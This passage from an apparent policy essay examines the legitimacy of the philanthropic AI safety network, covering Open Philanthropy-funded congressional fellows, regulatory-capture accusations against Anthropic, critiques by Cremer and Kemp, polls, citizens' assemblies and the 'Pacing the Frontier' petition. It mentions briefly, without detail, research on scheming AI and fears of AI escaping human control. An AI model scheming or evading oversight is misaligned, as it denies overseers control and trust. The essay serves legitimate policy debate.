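None of these methods is unusual in Washington. The U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026) lists Horizon's programme alongside those of scientific societies, universities and many other groups. People with money in AI also support lighter rules. Jacobin's *The “Moderate” Think Tank Pushing Dems to Loosen AI Rules* (2026) reports that the board of the Searchlight Institute, which has urged Democrats to regulate AI less, includes a donor with a stake in Nvidia. The AI safety network stands out mainly because one funder supports so many of the people who study the problem,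 propose the rules and advise the officials who write them.

### The charge of capture and the replies

The critics Politico quoted made two complaints. The first was that the network drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that lawmakers would neglect bias, misinformation and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said Congress has so little time for technology that it might pass only one law. A RAND spokesman answered that analysts can and should study catastrophic and present risks at the same time. That is true, but it doesn't answer Venkatasubramanian's point about Congress.

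The other complaint was about conflicts of interest. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have a policy interest. Open Philanthropy said on its website that its fellows would help draft legislation. Its funders had ties to two companies that the legislation would affect.

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the fellowship doesn't pursue particular policies, select people for their beliefs about AI risk or send them to particular offices. An August 2022 Open Philanthropy document had said the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Zwetsloot argued that government offices need technical staff partly so that corporate lobbyists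 don't overpower them, and hoped that programmes like his would one day be unnecessary. The senators' offices said that senators, not fellows, decided policy.

Moskovitz promised to put any profit from his Anthropic shares into philanthropy, which answers the charge that he wants rules that will make him richer. Some financial tie remains, because if Anthropic's value rose, his foundation would have more to give, including to organisations that assess Anthropic's models.

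The dispute over who gains from regulation mostly concerned licences for companies that build advanced AI. Critics said only the richest companies could meet the requirements, so licences would protect them from competition. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said rules for the most powerful models would burden only the richest companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Both effects are possible, because a rule that applies above a certain size costs the leaders money today but also raises costs for a smaller company that wants to catch up. The network's company allies also disagreed about licences. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to require them, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed them because they looked like "picking winners".

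In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reports in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture means bending rules to serve the companies they are supposed to control. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups.

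Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rejected the charge, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company, as Nolan (2025) describes in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

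Anthropic's support for regulation is consistent with Sacks's account, but it is equally consistent with the company believing its own warnings. Better evidence for his account would be Anthropic supporting a rule that did little for safety and hurt its rivals more than itself, or opposing a rule that would have made its own models safer. Sacks was not a neutral judge either, since he is a venture capitalist who invests in start-ups.

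In July, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported that Amodei had given $1 million to a political committee that supports AI safeguards (*Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). In September, Crozier (2026) questioned the independence of organisations that warn about AI with backing from Anthropic's allies (*Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*).

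These ties will probably strengthen. Anthropic has pledged 5 percent of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their stakes, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, links the next wave of safety funding to the same listings. Much of the money for checking AI companies would then depend on those companies' success.

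### Authority, openness and results

Critics and defenders often address different questions about legitimacy. They may be asking whether the people choosing have any authority to do so, whether outsiders can see and influence how they choose, or whether the results serve the people they affect.

Whether someone has the authority to choose a technology for everyone is a separate question from whether the choice turns out well. European governments had full authority to favour diesel, but the results were poor for people who lived near busy roads. A private foundation might choose an excellent AI design without any authority over the people who would have to live with it.

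The authority the network needs depends on what it does. A donor needs nobody's permission to pay for research on readable AI, and other researchers remain free to ignore it. When the same donor pays the salary of someone who helps a senator draft a law, the donor is closer to a decision that binds everyone, though the senator still has to accept the draft and Congress has to pass it.

The network's record on openness is mixed. Open Philanthropy published many of its grants, and Horizon lists its fellows on its website. But Levine wouldn't say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on Horizon's fellows since the first $3 million. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, emailed a licensing proposal to several people and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said this was because the proposal wasn't final.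 People often circulate drafts privately, but doing so gave members of the public who might have disliked the plan no chance to object.

The results are harder to judge, because people disagree about which results matter. Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, made this point in a 2023 *Science* editorial, "AI safety on whose terms?". Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024) summarises their argument that a purely technical approach to safety can't settle how to hold AI companies accountable or how to govern a technology that could transform society. For those questions, Lazar and Nelson want to consider AI's wider effects and the values of many groups.

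Their objection applies to paradigm steering. Suppose engineers find a design that always does what its owner intends. Someone who mainly fears an AI escaping human control would call it safe, but someone who mainly fears an employer or government with too much power might find it more dangerous than an unreliable design.

### Whose values decide which risks to take?

Cremer and Kemp develop this objection most fully. Both worked at research centres on existential risk, which includes human extinction, so they were criticising their own field. They trace its most influential ideas to what they call the techno-utopian approach. This combines a hope that technology will make people into something better, a moral theory that adds up the wellbeing of everyone who will ever live, and a belief that the far future matters most. An early definition of existential catastrophe by Bostrom includes a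 future in which people live well for a billion years but never reach advanced technology.

Cremer and Kemp argue that few people hold this combination of views, and that it affects which risks seem worth taking. Someone who thinks that stopping technological progress would be a catastrophe has a strong reason to look for a safer way to build powerful AI, but others may prefer not to build it. Differential technological development can therefore seem like a neutral compromise even though it has already ruled out not building powerful AI, the option many people would choose.

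They also doubt that it would work. Like Nielsen, they think it is hard to tell in advance which technologies are dangerous. They also question why speeding up some technologies and slowing down others worldwide should be easier than banning a few. As evidence that bans can work, they cite a 1976 convention against using changes to the environment as a weapon, which seems to have curtailed military research on weather control.

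Defenders of the field answer that people can want to prevent human extinction without holding an unusual philosophy. Cremer and Kemp largely accept this, and suggest that researchers study the risk of extinction separately from the question of which futures are desirable. Defenders can add that every field attracts people with particular values, and that other values dominate most other institutions. That is a good defence of the research itself, but a weaker one once the researchers propose rules for people who don't share their values.

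#### Why the network might steer anyway

Defenders of steering point out that AI companies already choose paradigms for everyone without public approval. No public body approved the architecture of Astra, although it may affect how well anyone can oversee later systems. If a company may choose a less readable design for commercial reasons, it seems odd that a charity may not pay for a more readable one. This is a fair reply to critics who object only to the charity. But it shows that the companies also lack legitimacy, which does not give the network any authority. It may be best for both to disclose more and for a public body to make the binding decisions.

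A second defence is that the subject requires expertise. Few voters could say whether a limit on opaque serial depth is better than a ban on looping, and a government without its own specialists would have to rely on what companies told it. Cremer and Kemp reply that diverse groups can solve problems better than more expert but uniform ones. They cite theoretical work by the social scientists Lu Hong and Scott Page, and argue that democracies should make fewer mistakes in the long run. Hong and Page's result holds only under certain conditions, including that every member of the group has some ability to solve the problem. It therefore supports involving a wider range of specialists more than it supports a public vote on network architecture.

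Expertise also doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable. A specialist may be able to estimate that a readable design would cut the risk of disaster by two percentage points and delay useful medicines by three years. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much people value the medicines and fear the disaster, and a specialist has no special authority on those questions.

Defenders can also repeat that refusing to steer only leaves the choice to the market. If a foundation could have made a disaster less likely but stayed out because it lacked a mandate, the people harmed would be unlikely to accept that reason. This argument is strongest when time is short and no public body is willing to act. It is weaker than it seems, though, because a funder that declines to steer can still pay for evidence, publish it, and leave the choice to a legislature.

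Funding research is very different from imposing rules on others. LawZero can spend its donors' money on Scientist AI, and nobody has to use the result. A treaty against latent reasoning would force every company to comply, so it needs far stronger public support. The difference shrinks when one funder pays for most of a field, because its grants then affect which designs have evidence behind them when a government decides.

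### What the public says it wants

Polls offer some evidence on whether the network's views differ from the public's. In 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts whether AI would have a positive or negative effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Only 17 percent of the public expected a positive effect, compared with 56 percent of the experts. But similar shares of both groups, 58 percent of the public and 56 percent of the experts, worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far.

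Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults in spring 2025, in partnership with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank. It asked people to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed.

These answers make it hard to argue that the network has imposed caution on an unwilling country. But Pew's experts had written for or spoken at AI conferences, and most of them probably do not work on catastrophic risk. "Safety" may also have meant fraud or privacy to many of Gallup's respondents. Neither poll asked about reasoning in words, brain emulation or guardrails, so no one can claim a mandate for a particular design from the results. If anything, the public's gloomier view of AI's benefits supports Cremer and Kemp,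 because people who expect little good from a technology have less reason to want a safer version of it and may prefer to do without it.

### How weak legitimacy can backfire

#### Political reaction

A technical proposal can become a partisan issue because of who supports it. If voters start to see readable reasoning as one company's cause, that company's opponents have a reason to reject it, even if it would protect them too. Sacks's attack on state safety laws as the product of one company's strategy shows how this could happen.

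It is much less clear that the network's weak legitimacy has already changed policy. An administration that disliked regulation might have opposed the same laws even if nobody could have pointed to the network's donors. The reaction also hasn't stopped politicians from acting. In September 2026 the New York State Assembly (2026) released a letter from the lead lawmakers behind what they called the country's three strongest state laws on advanced AI.

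Harvard's solar geoengineering experiment is a clearer example of research that failed for lack of public consent. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight into space. Harvard scientists wanted to release up to about two kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon 20 kilometres up and study how it behaved. In 2021 they planned a first flight in northern Sweden to test the equipment without releasing any dust. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, and Swedish environmental groups objected to the research and complained that nobody had consulted them. An advisory committee appointed by Harvard recommended postponing the flight until the scientists had consulted them. Harvard ended the project in 2024 without having released any dust.

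The flight posed almost no danger, but opponents worried about where the research might lead and who would control it. Earlier consultation might not have helped, because some of them rejected solar geoengineering altogether. Still, the scientists lost the chance to gather evidence that both sides could have used. A safety group that tested a new AI design could meet similar opposition if people saw the test as the first step towards a decision already made.

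#### Distrust of sound findings

Funding ties can also make people discount warnings that are correct. In an example with invented numbers, an official thinks a new model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. A testing group warns about 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones. If the official trusts the group, a warning raises the chance of danger to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%

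Another official suspects that the group's donors profit from alarm, and believes it would warn about half of all safe models. After the same warning, this official's estimate is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 31%

If both officials act only when danger is more likely than not, the first restricts the model and the second lets it go ahead, even though the tests were equally good in both cases.

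People already reason this way about real organisations. Bass (2026) made a common kind of complaint, arguing that METR can't give independent assessments of Anthropic's models because its funders hold Anthropic stock. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned publicly about superintelligence, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel at first largely accepted the story. He later called it part of an organised media campaign in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), though he thought Coxon's fear was sincere. A tie to a funder is a good reason to check a finding, but it can't show that the finding is wrong. Other researchers can try to reproduce METR's measurements of how long a task agents can complete, for example.

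#### Narrow assumptions

A close network can also choose the wrong technology because its members share the same blind spots. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where researchers and funders often work in the same few buildings and are sometimes friends or partners. Many publish on their own forums because conferences take months to review a paper, but this means fewer outsiders check the work.

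Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has called enthusiasm for one kind of interpretability research "misguided" and attributes that enthusiasm to Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers around them. Language researchers complain that newcomers to this work rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream academic venues. Other researchers compared studies of scheming AI with research from 50 years ago, in which scientists who hoped to find language in apes read too much into what they saw. These critics took the risk of scheming seriously, so they wanted stronger evidence.

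If one funder favours a paradigm, the same pressures could produce a lot of research that seems to support it. Shared errors limited Cotra's survey in the same way, on a smaller scale. But members of the network have disagreed in public about RLHF, agents, emulation and Astra. *Transformer*, which printed all this criticism, gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving.

### What the remedies have achieved

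Cremer and Kemp want researchers to submit their policy recommendations to assemblies of ordinary citizens, and the field to recruit people with more varied backgrounds and values. They argue that the public would reject extreme measures that a small group might talk itself into.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for an AI model, a list of principles that developers use to train it. Participants proposed 1,127 rules and cast more than 38,000 votes on one another's proposals. About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own, but it put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one small model on each constitution and found that the two did about equally well at language and mathematics, while the model trained on the public's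 constitution showed less social bias.

The experiment showed that public input need not make a model less useful. It also had a small effect on a real product, because Anthropic later added a disability rights principle from the exercise to Claude 3's constitution. But Anthropic chose the question and decided which results to use. It asked participants how a chatbot should behave, and gave them no say in whether to build a more powerful one or which architecture to use.

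Citizens' assemblies go further by giving randomly chosen people time to hear from experts and argue. Their effect depends mostly on what happens afterwards. In 2017, an Irish assembly recommended legalising abortion. The government then held a referendum, and 66 percent of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. In France, an assembly of 150 citizens produced 149 proposals on climate change by 2020. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but the government weakened or dropped many of them. The members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

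Belgium convened 60 citizens to discuss AI in 2024, but their advice was not binding. Members of an assembly on AI paradigms would also have to rely on specialists to explain the options, and many of the available specialists have ties to the companies or the network. The organisers could let critics choose some of the speakers. An assembly would be better suited to deciding how much performance to give up for readable reasoning than to choosing a limit on opaque serial depth.

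Meanwhile, the people who build AI have begun to ask governments to take more of the responsibility. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, Pachocki, Leike and Schulman, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of progress.

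The signatories sought a decision from a body with public authority and did not propose to set the pace themselves, so their statement avoids the main objection to the network. They did not call for an immediate slowdown, but the statement partly answers Cremer and Kemp's complaint that people worried about AI seldom consider stopping. It doesn't solve the problem of representation, since the US government answers only to Americans and the signatories work for the companies that any limit would affect.

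Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that the signers of the “Pacing the Frontier” petition wanted outside help because no company can risk slowing down alone. Within a week, the petition had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison (2026). On 4 August, Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, announced his support and called for mandatory rules in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026).

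The state lawmakers went further in their September letter. They asked the companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing development, and to keep to it until progress on safety had clearly overtaken progress on capabilities. Schulman had also hoped that companies would start designing such mechanisms before the federal government got involved. A voluntary agreement could begin sooner than a law or a treaty, but the companies would decide how fast to go, and the public would have no vote on it.
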